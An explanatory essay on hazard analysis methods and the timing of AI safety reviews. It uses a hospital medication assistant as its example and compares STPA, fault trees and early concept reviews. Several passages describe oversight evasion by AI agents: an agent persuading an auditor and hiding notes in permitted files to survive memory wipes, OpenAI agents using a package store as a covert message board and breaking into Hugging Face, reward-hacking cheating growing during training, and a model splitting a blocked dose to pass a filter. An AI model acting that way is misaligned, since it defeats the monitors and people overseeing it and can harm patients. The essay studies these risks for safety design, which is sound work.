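In the fourth step, the analysts look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. The assistant might order penicillin for an allergic patient because the allergy field is blank. The model treats the blank field as "no allergies" when nobody has asked the patient, and the nurse makes the same mistake. In another scenario, the doctor wrote the allergy in a free-text note that the feed doesn't copy.

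The analysts can turn the first scenario into a design requirement: *The record must distinguish "no known allergies" from "not yet asked", and the system must not place a penicillin order while the field reads "not yet asked".* The software company should write this check as ordinary code beside the dose filter, because an instruction to the model works only when the model follows it.

The order that arrives after a nurse has given the dose by hand has a different cause. The nurse recorded the dose, but the assistant was still working from an older copy of the record. This leads to a second requirement: *Just before placing an order, the assistant must read the current list of doses given. If it cannot, it must hold the order and alert the nurse.*

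Both requirements give testers something specific to try, such as a blank allergy field or a feed that stops halfway through an order. But the second also creates a new control action, "hold an order", which the analysts have to add to the map and examine with the same four questions. For example, if the assistant holds an urgent antibiotic for too long, the patient goes without it.

### Hazards that start in development

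The ward is an invented and fairly tidy example. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tried STPA on three kinds of real AI system. The first was an alarm, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous illness, in premature babies. The second was a Canadian program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each change. The third was image generators that artists use to plan videos.

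Rismani carried out the analyses and her co-authors reviewed them. For the sepsis alarm she had only a preliminary meeting with its developers and a published paper, whereas for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. For each system, the team drew three boundaries around different parts of its development and use, which made nine control maps in all.

The most common unsafe actions were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin, which an FMEA might well have found. The analysis produced more distinctive findings by treating the developers as controllers too. For example, the team that prepares data for the sepsis alarm could choose variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, even though the alarm is meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything. A model trained on those variables could score well on old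 records but be of little use to a baby whose doctor has noticed nothing. Testing it on similar records would not reveal the mistake.

Rismani and colleagues also found hazards in how teams work together. An image model's developers might receive the wrong safety requirements, or have too little time to meet the right ones before launch. Developers often used data that another group had collected earlier, and had no way to report problems back to that group. This gap appears on a control map as a missing line of feedback.

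The study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems but weaker evidence that they should prefer it, because the team did not run any other method on the same systems for comparison. STPA was also limited in analysing the model itself, since developers choose the data and the training method but do not directly control what the model learns. It describes relationships in terms of command and feedback, which poorly fits some human relationships, such as two colleagues reaching a decision together.

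### An untrusted agent

None of those three systems was an agent, but Mylius (2025) analysed a hypothetical one in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The agent runs experiments inside an AI company and can read the company's secret code, but the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for this arrangement. Mylius used STPA to look for ways the agent could send the code outside the company.

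The safeguards in the scenario include a weaker but trusted model that watches the agent, a human auditor and a team that can shut everything down. Mylius listed 18 hazards and followed one of them. From a long table of unsafe actions he chose four to examine in detail, as a cross-section of different kinds of cause:

- The safety team delays a shutdown after detecting an attempted theft, because the company wants the research finished and security staff lack the authority to insist.
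- The software sends a command to wipe the agent's memory, a bug stops the wipe, and nothing checks whether it worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a suspicious piece of code is harmless, and nobody checks the auditor's decision.
- The agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit and uses them as notes, so it remembers its plans after its memory has been wiped.

A test of the agent's skill at stealing code would not cover the first two. The auditor's case also requires both a channel through which the agent can influence the auditor and an auditor who is open to persuasion.

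Mylius had no real deployment to check his findings against, but events the following summer resembled two of them. OpenAI's agents used a permitted package store as a message board, and staff on call let a run continue after a security alert. The resemblance is loose, since Mylius's agent was leaving notes for itself, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the decision to continue to commercial pressure in its account. Similarities are also easy to find in hindsight. Still, Mylius described a permitted storage area as a hidden channel ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

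Mylius acknowledges that finding gaps in the earlier safety case is only weak evidence of STPA's value, because that case was a sketch and was not presented as complete. He also accepts that another systematic method might have reached similar results.

### Comparisons between methods

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, compared the methods more directly by applying several of them, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, to a real reactor design. A plant of that design had already had an accident, but the analysts did not know about it. According to Teikari, only STPA produced a scenario that matched the accident.

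The analysts' ignorance makes this comparison the closest to a blind test. But the result depends on a single accident, and Teikari took it from an introductory guide to STPA, whose writers had a stake in the method. Teikari doesn't say who applied each method or how many hazards they found, so the STPA analysts may have done better because they were more skilled.

In the other comparisons that Teikari describes, someone carried out an STPA of a system that had already been analysed. A researcher named Song did this for a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada and found more hazards, failure modes and causes than the system's existing FMEA contained, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

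An MIT team that included Leveson worked with the Japanese space agency to analyse an uncrewed cargo ship for the International Space Station. Using STPA, they found every cause in the agency's fault trees and some that the trees lacked, such as a delayed command, delayed feedback and a controller with an incorrect model of the spacecraft.

The third comparison covered NextGen, the programme to move US air traffic control from ground equipment to satellites. The official analysis used fault trees and assigned probabilities to human errors, as though they happened at random. Fleming and colleagues objected that nobody can verify such a number and that it does not help prevent the error. Their STPA included the communication errors from the fault trees and found more reasons for them.

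These studies all favour STPA, but their design gave it an advantage. The STPA analysts came second and could learn from the earlier work. Some also worked with the method's inventor, Leveson, and in 2014 Teikari found few applications without her or her students. Nobody then gave a fresh team the same time to improve the FMEA or the fault trees. The studies therefore show much less about what STPA missed than about what the older analyses missed. Teikari's summaries give no totals for any of the three.

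The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, sponsored a later study of whether its staff could learn STPA. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on seminars and workshops for 59 staff members. In the exercises, participants found real flaws in control systems that teams using older methods had overlooked. This suggests that newcomers can learn STPA, at least with an expert beside them. But the study was exploratory and had no control group, and Thomas, an engineer who wrote the handbook with Leveson, both taught the workshops and wrote up the findings.

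### Why one method wasn't enough

EPRI's work did not show that STPA was clearly the best method. EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, drew up six criteria for judging methods. A good method had to describe the plant as a whole, including its people, and rank the risks. It also had to identify new kinds of digital failure, new interactions between parts and the effects of both on the plant, and show how the digital parts related to the rest.

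Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power*, report that fault trees and STPA both did well but neither met all the criteria. STPA was good at revealing new digital failures, and fault trees were poor at it. But an STPA ends in a list of dangerous commands, and a fault tree, unlike that list, shows which commands could cause the accident alone and which would also need another failure, such as a broken pump.

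EPRI and Sandia therefore combined the two methods. Analysts use STPA to find unsafe commands, then add them to the fault tree as events. Williams and Clark demonstrated this on an invented but realistic system for supplying water to a reactor's steam generators. The ordinary fault tree gave 36 combinations of events that would disable the system, and the combined tree gave 256. Of the 220 new combinations, 120 mixed unsafe commands with broken hardware and 100 involved unsafe commands alone. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the combinations, so engineers could spend less effort on them.

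The jump from 36 to 256 looks more dramatic than it is, because each added event can combine with many others. In *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, Williams and Clark repeated the exercise on a small laboratory rig that pumps water through a tank. Events rose about fourfold, from seven to 30, while combinations rose almost fifteenfold, from 12 to 176. They also found, more usefully, that two of the rig's digital components could each drain the tank without any other part going wrong.

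Backups are another reason for using both methods. Shorthill and colleagues note that analysts ideally carry out STPA early, before designers have added any backups, and that it does not focus on them. Fault trees handle backups easily. When Shorthill and colleagues combined the methods to analyse a reactor's shutdown system, the single points of failure they found included a software fault shared by every copy of a processor. A hospital could create the same weakness by using a second copy of the language model to check the first, because both copies would probably misread a blank allergy field in the same way.

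### How far to trust the results

The quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the people who do it. Teikari rates the expertise that STPA requires as high, against medium for FMEA and HAZOP. According to Thomas, the regulator's staff were also concerned about competence after their workshops, because they had no criteria for judging an applicant's analysts and did not yet understand how much the results depended on their competence. On the ward, an analyst who has never worked a night shift might draw a map on which the doctor always enters allergies straight away. The rest of the analysis would then be wrong, however tidy and traceable it was.

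STPA also produces no probabilities, so a hospital with 14 unsafe actions on its list must rely on judgement or add a ranking method to decide which to deal with first. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide to new and severe AI risks, for which there is little data. That is reasonable for an agent that steals code, but less so for wrong drug orders, because a hospital can count them.

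Testers can measure how often a language model goes wrong, because its answers vary. This makes it different from ordinary code, which is either correct or incorrect, the reason Teikari gives for arguing that probabilities make no sense for software. But if an analyst measures the model's error rate on clean test records and uses it in a fault tree for a ward with worse records, the result will be precise but misleading.

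The work takes time, though perhaps less than its reputation suggests. In a pilot that Mylius describes, Google tried STPA on the reliability of its own services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, describe a US missile-defence system that had already gone through the standard analyses. Two people spent three months on an STPA and found so many flaws that repairs delayed deployment by six months. Supporters of the method like to repeat both success stories, and a pilot that found nothing would be less likely to be reported.

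The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these comparisons followed the systems afterwards to see whether the ones with longer hazard lists had fewer accidents. A longer list could even do harm if reviewers run out of time before they reach the entry that matters, and Song's extra findings at Darlington show that additions can be minor. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists standards and guides for cars, aircraft, defence equipment and nuclear controls that name the method. This shows that the method has professional acceptance, but many methods have gained that without a trial.

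A fair trial of hazard analysis methods would give several teams the same documents and the same number of hours, and assign each team a method by lot. The organisers would know of real flaws in the system that the teams did not. They would count the flaws each team found, along with false alarms, and weight them by severity. Until someone runs such a trial on AI systems, the case for STPA is mainly that it prompts analysts to look for kinds of causes that an FMEA does not, such as late feedback and mistaken beliefs.

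### Drafting the analysis with a language model

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, proposes using a language model to automate parts of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps. The aim is to make an analysis take fewer hours and depend less on scarce safety engineers. The paper illustrates the proposal with a running example.

Mylius also thinks the method suits language models, because it breaks the analysis into small, defined tasks that leave a record a person can check. He does not report testing this. He cites a 2025 study by Graydon and Lehman on using language models to produce safety arguments, in which they concluded that such uses should count as experimental until further research shows that they work. Mylius expects newer models to be considerably more reliable.

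Some steps look easier to hand over to a model than others. Once the control map exists, asking four questions about each action is repetitive, and a nurse or an engineer can quickly reject a silly answer. Drafting the map is harder because much of what belongs on it is not written down. A model working from OpenAI's plans for its test laboratory would probably have left out the link through the package store. The manuals for the hospital assistant would describe the data feed in detail but probably wouldn't mention that doctors sometimes type in allergies an hour late.

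Someone reviewing a fluent draft is also in the nurse's position, approving a plausible proposal with only the information on the screen. Before relying on such drafts, the hospital could remove a known connection from the documents it gives the model and check whether the reviewers notice that it is missing from the map.

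## Whether a review can come before the design is settled

The third premise is that reviewers can find hazards early, while the design is still easy to change. This requires that a system's purpose, its authority and its place in the organisation determine many of its hazards before anyone works out the details. Changes must also be easier to make early than late, and early findings must still hold when the system is finished, which is the hardest condition for AI systems to meet.

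### Finding hazards in a concept

A project begins with a concept of operations, a document in ordinary language about what the system is for, who will use it and how. It contains little design detail and many unstated assumptions. Analysts can do a preliminary hazard analysis at this point, but the result is often too vague for designers to use. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives an example from a plan to reorganise US air traffic. The official analysis gave "Human error" as the cause of one hazard and suggested "extensive testing" as the remedy for software errors.

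Fleming and Leveson propose Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which produces the same kind of control map as STPA but starts from the text of the concept. After naming the hazards, analysts go through the document passage by passage. They ask who or what is acting, and whether it gives commands, carries them out, reports back or is the thing under control. They turn the answers into small control loops and join these into one map. They then look for safety duties that nobody holds or that conflict with another goal, for controllers that lack feedback or the means to act, and for controllers that could contradict one another.

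In the air traffic plan, software would compute a path through space and time for each flight. Controllers on the ground would have to keep aircraft apart and keep each one on its agreed path. Fleming and Leveson noticed that these duties can conflict. If an aircraft has strayed and another is now in the way, an instruction to return to the path could bring the two dangerously close. They therefore required that keeping aircraft apart take priority in every procedure, program and display.

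They also found that an aircraft might receive one path from the controllers and a different one from its airline's dispatchers. One remedy was for the dispatchers to drop out of the negotiation shortly before departure. At the concept stage, this change only required redrawing a diagram, but it would take much more work after the airlines had bought software and trained their dispatchers to negotiate.

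Both problems follow from who has authority over what, so analysts could find them without any test data. Fleming and Leveson conclude that STECA finds many more kinds of scenario than a preliminary hazard analysis. But they invented the method, chose the entries to compare, and give no count of scenarios or false alarms. It is also unclear whether the concept stage needs its own method. Fleming and Leveson thought STPA was more useful once a design had some detail, but *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* (Leveson, 2020) uses STPA itself to produce safety requirements at the concept stage.

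### What the hospital can know before it has a model

A reviewer can see from the concept of the hospital assistant alone, before anyone has chosen a model, that the nurse and the assistant rely on the same record. The nurse may therefore have no independent way to notice a mistake.

Other hazards become visible later, as the table shows.

| Hazard | What it depends on | Earliest point to find it |
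|---|---|---|
| The nurse approves penicillin because the allergy is missing from the record | She and the assistant use the same record | Concept |
| The assistant orders a dose that a nurse has already given by hand | Both can start a treatment | Concept |
| The manager suspends the assistant on a night when nobody is free to write orders | Staffing, and the manager's authority | Concept |
| The model reads pounds as kilograms | The specifications of the record system and the model's input | Detailed design |
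| The dose filter passes an overdose for a child | The data that the filter receives | Detailed design |
| The model overlooks an allergy that is in the record | What the model has learned | Tests of the trained model |
| After the filter blocks a large dose, the model splits it into two smaller orders | What the model has learned | Tests of the trained model with its tools |
| The model's reasons are so convincing that the nurse stops checking | The model's writing and the nurse's habits | Trials with real nurses |

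Reviewers can address some hazards early, even some that depend on what a model learns. Anyone who sees that the filter checks one order at a time can ask what two orders would do together. The software company can then make the filter add up a patient's orders over a day, which protects the patient whichever model the company buys. But reviewers cannot tell from the concept whether a particular model will split doses across orders, or how often.

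OpenAI's test laboratory also had both kinds of hazard. A reviewer who asked what the isolated agents had in common could have found the package store before the first run. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would use the store to organise an attack.

Fleming and Leveson repeat an estimate that 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety are made during early concept development. The figure comes from a 1984 report on aircraft and counts decisions, not hazards, so the hospital can learn little from it about how many of the hazards on its own list a concept review would catch.

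### The price of a late change

Many software engineers believe that a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. The usual explanation is that other work builds on the mistake. One wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and pages of instructions that someone then has to change. The best-known evidence is in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large projects at companies such as IBM. In his chart, the cost of a fix in the larger projects rises about a hundredfold before delivery.

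Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, looked for the evidence behind this belief and found little. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or related work, and they found only nine sources that used data from real projects. One published table presented nine sets of figures as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's came from real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

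They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. For each defect, developers had logged the phase in which it arose, the phase in which they removed it and the time they spent. These are some of the median times per defect.

| Phase in which the defect arose | Removed early | Removed late |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes, at design inspection | 11 minutes, in system testing |
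| Planning | 8 minutes, at requirements review | 24 minutes, in unit testing |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, at requirements review | 24 minutes, in system testing |
| Design | 11 minutes, at design review | 13 minutes, in system testing |
| Coding | 10 minutes, at code review | 13 minutes, in system testing |

Only the threefold rise for planning defects was statistically significant. Menzies and colleagues concluded that the effect is not a general law and may be a relic of older ways of programming.

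The data rule out a hundredfold rise in the time needed to fix mistakes found later in these projects. They do not rule out a smaller rise for mistakes in the requirements, which an early review is meant to catch. The slowest tenth of requirements mistakes took at least 42 minutes to fix at the requirements review and at least 126 minutes in system testing, but fix times varied so much that the analysis could not distinguish this increase from chance.

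The projects were also small. The median team had six people and worked for about two months, and Boehm's own curve was flatter for small projects. The data stop before delivery, so they leave out repairs to systems that customers already use. All the teams followed a method with frequent reviews and inspections, and they removed 44% of defects before coding. Late fixes may have been easy partly because of this early review. Menzies and colleagues doubt that the method could have eliminated such a large effect, though they disclose that two of them worked for the institute that promotes the method.

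They also mention a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, where design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to code and tests. Boehm attributed this to removing the risks in the basic structure early. If he was right, the case supports early review even though it contradicts his steep curve.

Programming time is also a poor measure of how hard a hazard is to remove. The hospital can change the dose filter's limit in a minute at any time. Adding "not yet asked" to the allergy field is much harder after every ward has gone live, because someone must redesign the screens, retrain the staff and work out what thousands of existing blanks mean.

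OpenAI has had to make late changes of this kind. After the Hugging Face incident, it strengthened the isolation of its research environments and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. The new monitoring increases the computing power used for the model activity it covers by an estimated 20%. OpenAI would have needed extra computing power for monitoring even if it had planned for it from the start, but it might not have had to stop work and move to safer environments.

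### Evidence from weapons programmes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has compared weapons programmes that held a preliminary design review before committing to development with those that didn't. Its *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) gives results for 21 programmes.

| | Review before development | No review before development |
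|---|---|---|
| Change in cost per unit | 13.1% decrease | 33.6% increase |
| Growth in schedule | 11.6% | 46.3% |

The gap is 46.7 percentage points for cost and 34.7 for schedule. Defense One (2022) later reported somewhat smaller reductions from GAO's work, 36% in cost growth and 31% in schedule growth.

These differences are large, but GAO calls the link a correlation, and it may have another explanation. A programme that uses familiar technology can finish its preliminary design sooner, and would probably run into fewer problems even without the review. The way GAO measures growth could also matter, because a cost estimate made after a design review should be better, so costs will appear to grow less even if the weapon is no cheaper.

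Larger orders also lower the cost per unit. If a missile programme has $1 billion in fixed costs and each missile costs another $1 million, doubling the order from 1,000 to 2,000 missiles cuts the unit cost from $2 million to $1.5 million with no improvement in the engineering. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2019) complained that GAO's report that year could not separate the effect of larger orders from other reasons for a fall in total costs. But larger orders would not explain why programmes with an early review also kept closer to their schedules.

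In another 2020 report, on 21 major programmes, GAO found no clear relationship between contract type and a programme's results, while programmes that followed practices such as early design review generally did better. That makes contract type a less likely cause of the gap, but it doesn't rule out the difficulty of the technology. With so few programmes, one or two disasters could also shift an average a long way.

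GAO measured cost and delay, not accidents, so its figures support the idea that an early review can save money but don't directly show how many hazards it catches. GAO also doesn't treat one thorough early review as enough. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2024) contrasts the Pentagon's slow, linear development with that of leading companies, which repeat cycles of design, development and production. Early review can fit into these cycles as long as nobody treats the first review as final.

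### Reviewing a model that does not exist

Training produces both what a model can do and what it tends to do. The main objection to early review of AI is therefore that a review before training examines a system whose most important part is missing.

The Hugging Face incident supports the objection. Cheating had increased during training, so reviewers of an earlier version would have seen a model that cheated less than the one that broke in.

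Some assumptions remain untested after training. Engineers may add a component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. They test it on unusual inputs they have collected, assuming that these resemble the ones the system will encounter later. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

A developer can narrow the gap by training at a smaller scale first. In August 2026, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI was using smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The hold followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach a level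 of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as Critical.

Smaller runs are a good test of the system around the model. If a monitor misses a forbidden connection in a small run, OpenAI has no reason to trust it in a large one. A small run that finds no problems is weaker evidence than one that does, because cheating that grows with training may be too rare to notice in a short run, and a trial with ten agents might never produce a shared message board. OpenAI can also interpret an ambiguous result however it likes unless it decides beforehand which results would stop the large run.

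### Forecasting from scale

Developers can also use small runs to predict the results of a larger one. The National Academies describe how engineers plot a component's accuracy against the amount of training data while they are still writing requirements. The engineers use this learning curve to estimate how much data they need to reach a target accuracy.

Suppose the hospital assistant's model gets 8% of orders wrong after training on 1,000 records and 4% after training on 10,000. Learning curves often follow a power law,

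error = a × n^(−b),

where n is the number of records and a and b are constants. Here each tenfold increase in data halves the error, so the forecast is 2% at 100,000 records and 1% at a million.

But suppose that 1% of orders will always be wrong because the record lacks a fact the model needs. The curve is then

error = 1% + a × n^(−b),

with different values of a and b. This curve also gives 8% and 4% in the small runs, but it gives about 2.3% at 100,000 records and 1.6% at a million, and it never falls below 1%. The two small runs cannot distinguish between the curves. A third run might, if the engineers measured its error precisely enough.

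The National Academies make a related distinction between uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty from sources such as noise or unmeasured facts. A learning curve can help the hospital find out early which kind it mostly has. But a curve of average error does not predict new kinds of error, such as splitting a blocked dose into two orders.

### Checkpoints and early safety cases

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Testing checkpoints lets the developer follow the real model as it changes instead of relying on a smaller substitute. The intervals between tests matter because a developer that tests each time the total computing power used in training doubles will do half of the training between its last two tests.

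*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeating tests after set increases in training computation and after fixed periods of time. It includes the fixed periods because people can make a model more capable without training it further, for example by giving it new tools or better instructions. In the hospital, a tool that lets the model write in patients' notes could immediately create new hazards.

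A review at checkpoints still comes later than Fleming and Leveson intend, because the developer has already chosen the data and the training method. Developers can record the reasons for those choices in a safety case if they begin it early enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that engineers in established safety-critical industries begin a safety case at the start of development and revise it until the system is retired. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rely mainly on tests of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing.

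One of their examples is a model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer can remove relevant material from the training data only before training. Later, the developer can still train the model to refuse and add safeguards around the model. If the developer skipped the filtering and starts the safety case after training, it can document the omission but can no longer filter the data used to train that model.

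For the hospital, an early draft might contain two claims. The first is that the system never places a penicillin order while the allergy field reads "not yet asked". Ordinary code enforces this, so testers can check it before anyone has chosen a model, and the claim should still hold if the model changes. The second is that the model notices 99% of allergies in free-text notes. The draft has to leave the evidence for this claim blank until there is a model to test, and testers have to gather new evidence whenever the model changes.

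The danger of an early draft is that people start defending it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and mention Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That is a reasonable account of what a safety case should do, but their worked example has placeholders where the test results would go, so it illustrates the structure without showing that an early draft leads to a safer model.

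### Doing most of the work before training

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, want developers to do most of their risk work before the final training run. A developer would first set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. It would then choose measurable signs of danger, such as a score on hacking tasks, and decide how strong its protections must be at each score. In their fictional example, if a model reaches 60% on a set of hacking tasks, the developer must have a specified level of security in place to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

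The developer would use scaling laws to predict which thresholds the model will cross, and prepare the protections in advance. During training and before release, the model would still need to be measured against the thresholds and to undergo open-ended red teaming, in which people look for dangers that nobody listed. If the model crossed a threshold and the protections fell short, development would stop until they were ready.

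Campos and colleagues give two reasons for this timing. Some protections, especially against theft or escape, take a long time to build. Work done well before deployment is also under less pressure to compromise to meet a release date.

The plan is a sensible answer to the objection about missing models, because it only requires the developer to decide in advance what it will do about each possible result. The hospital could likewise decide that if the model misses more than one in 500 recorded allergies, a separate program must compare every order with the allergy list before the nurse sees it. The hospital can write and test that program while it is still choosing a model.

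The weak point is the numerical threshold. The hospital can use its records to estimate how many missed allergies lead to injuries, but an AI developer has far less basis for turning a score on hacking tasks into a yearly chance of economic damage. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, but accept that such links remain hard to establish with current methods. A threshold based on a poor estimate could let a dangerous model through or stop a harmless one, and would look more precise than it was.

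### Releasing rough practices early

Holden Karnofsky starts from this weakness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argues that AI companies should develop their risk practices the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing its problems and improving it. He means releasing early commitments and procedures, not untested models.

His argument depends on a contrast between AI and older industries. Risk assessment for a nuclear plant concentrates on a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core, and a drug trial measures effects on predefined signs of health. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer. To judge whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, a company would need to know which steps AI makes easier, for which weapons and for which people. Nobody can study this before the systems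 exist.

Karnofsky thinks that well-grounded, quantified answers may be impossible until dangerous systems exist, and that mature practices could take decades to develop. He thinks it is unrealistic to delay either AI development or all risk management for that long. He prefers commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", even when they are vague and poorly justified at first. Google DeepMind, for example, described its 2024 safety framework as exploratory and expected it to change.

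Karnofsky's approach overlaps with the SaferAI plan. He also asks for some thought in advance, because a company writes an if-then commitment before the capability arrives, and Campos and colleagues cite him for the if-then form. They disagree about how much justification a threshold needs before a company relies on it. Campos and colleagues fault the existing company frameworks for having no clear risk tolerance, little quantification and no systematic search for risks. Karnofsky expects early versions to lack rigour, and would rather critics asked how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the questions they left open.

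Iteration works well when early mistakes are small and easy to see. If the hospital sets its allergy threshold too loosely, the pharmacist will catch some of the bad orders and the hospital can then tighten the threshold. A company that sets its threshold for biological weapons too loosely may learn of the mistake from an attack. Yet Karnofsky's case against heavy analysis is strongest for risks like this, because there is so little to analyse. For such risks, a cautious provisional threshold seems better than a confident calculation or a loose first draft, though it may hold back some harmless models.

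Iteration also depends on people acting on the mistakes they see, and OpenAI's early sightings of the message board did not prevent the break-in.

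## When reviews are held and what each one decides

The result of a safety review does not stay valid forever, so an organisation has to decide when to review a system again. It can tie the next review to a milestone, a trigger or a date. A milestone is a planned step in the project, such as the start of training, the first use by staff or the public release. A trigger is an event or measurement that calls for a review whenever it occurs, such as a model passing a capability threshold, the addition of a tool or an incident. Date-based reviews take place at fixed intervals.

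AI developers usually hold reviews at more than one stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares company policies, lists the typical times for evaluations as during training, before deployment and after deployment.

### What each schedule misses

Reviews tied to milestones cover only the steps that someone has planned. Suppose the hospital reviews its assistant before opening it to every ward, and three months later the software company switches to the developer's new version of the model. The hospital holds no review because no ward has opened. The developer may have tested the new version carefully, but not with this hospital's records, dose filter and nurses. A review before deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing.

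The hospital could make any change of model trigger a new review of the assistant. This works only if the software company tells the hospital about the change, which the contract should require. People also have to respond to the trigger. OpenAI's alert of 27 June led staff to find agents using the package store as a message board, but the run continued.

Another difficulty is deciding what should trigger a review. Under OpenAI's first safety framework, the company was to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training computation doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defends this short interval by citing in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions. Earlier research had found that this ability fully emerged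 over a fivefold increase in computation.

A developer that tests each time computation doubles will test at least twice during any fivefold increase, so it has a good chance of seeing an ability that emerges over that range while the ability is still growing. But an ability that emerges over a 1.5-fold increase can fall entirely between two tests. Giving the system a new tool would also not set off a test if the trigger is based on computation.

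Calendar reviews can catch changes that nobody listed as triggers. If the night nurses gradually get used to approving orders without reading them, no single event marks the change, and a review every six months may be the hospital's only chance to notice. The drawback is that when reviews are six months apart, a change made at a random moment goes unreviewed for three months on average.

AI developers now release models too quickly for long intervals between reviews. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases (its most advanced models) at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. Each six-monthly review would have covered about one new model at the 2023 pace, but would cover three or four at the 2026 pace.

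### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI set out its current milestones in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes this process in detail.

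OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, stop dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring looks for abnormal behaviour so that people or software can step in. How much OpenAI relies on each one changes from stage to stage.

In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm, because it doesn't think it can rely on alignment alone yet. It trains frontier models behind three barriers: a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically calls security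 staff and stops the work.

OpenAI gives three reasons for such strict controls at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And during training the models take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

At internal deployment, the model is no longer isolated. Staff use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk because the model can now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Safety then depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

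Before this step, OpenAI tests how well aligned the model is and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if, for example, it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. Some of the tests replay records of real work from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model behaves in the same situations. A replay comes closer to testing the whole system than invented questions do, but it can't show how staff would respond to the new model.

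External deployment brings in many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. Before this step, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests and publishes the results in a system card. It also uses outside testers for its most capable models. Reviewers recheck the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, alignment and classifiers still matter, but OpenAI also investigates past activity, partly because it can then connect evidence from several accounts.

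A weakness of the review between stages is that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company, doesn't have to examine every decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group may examine the decisions at each stage. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

### When an incident calls for a review

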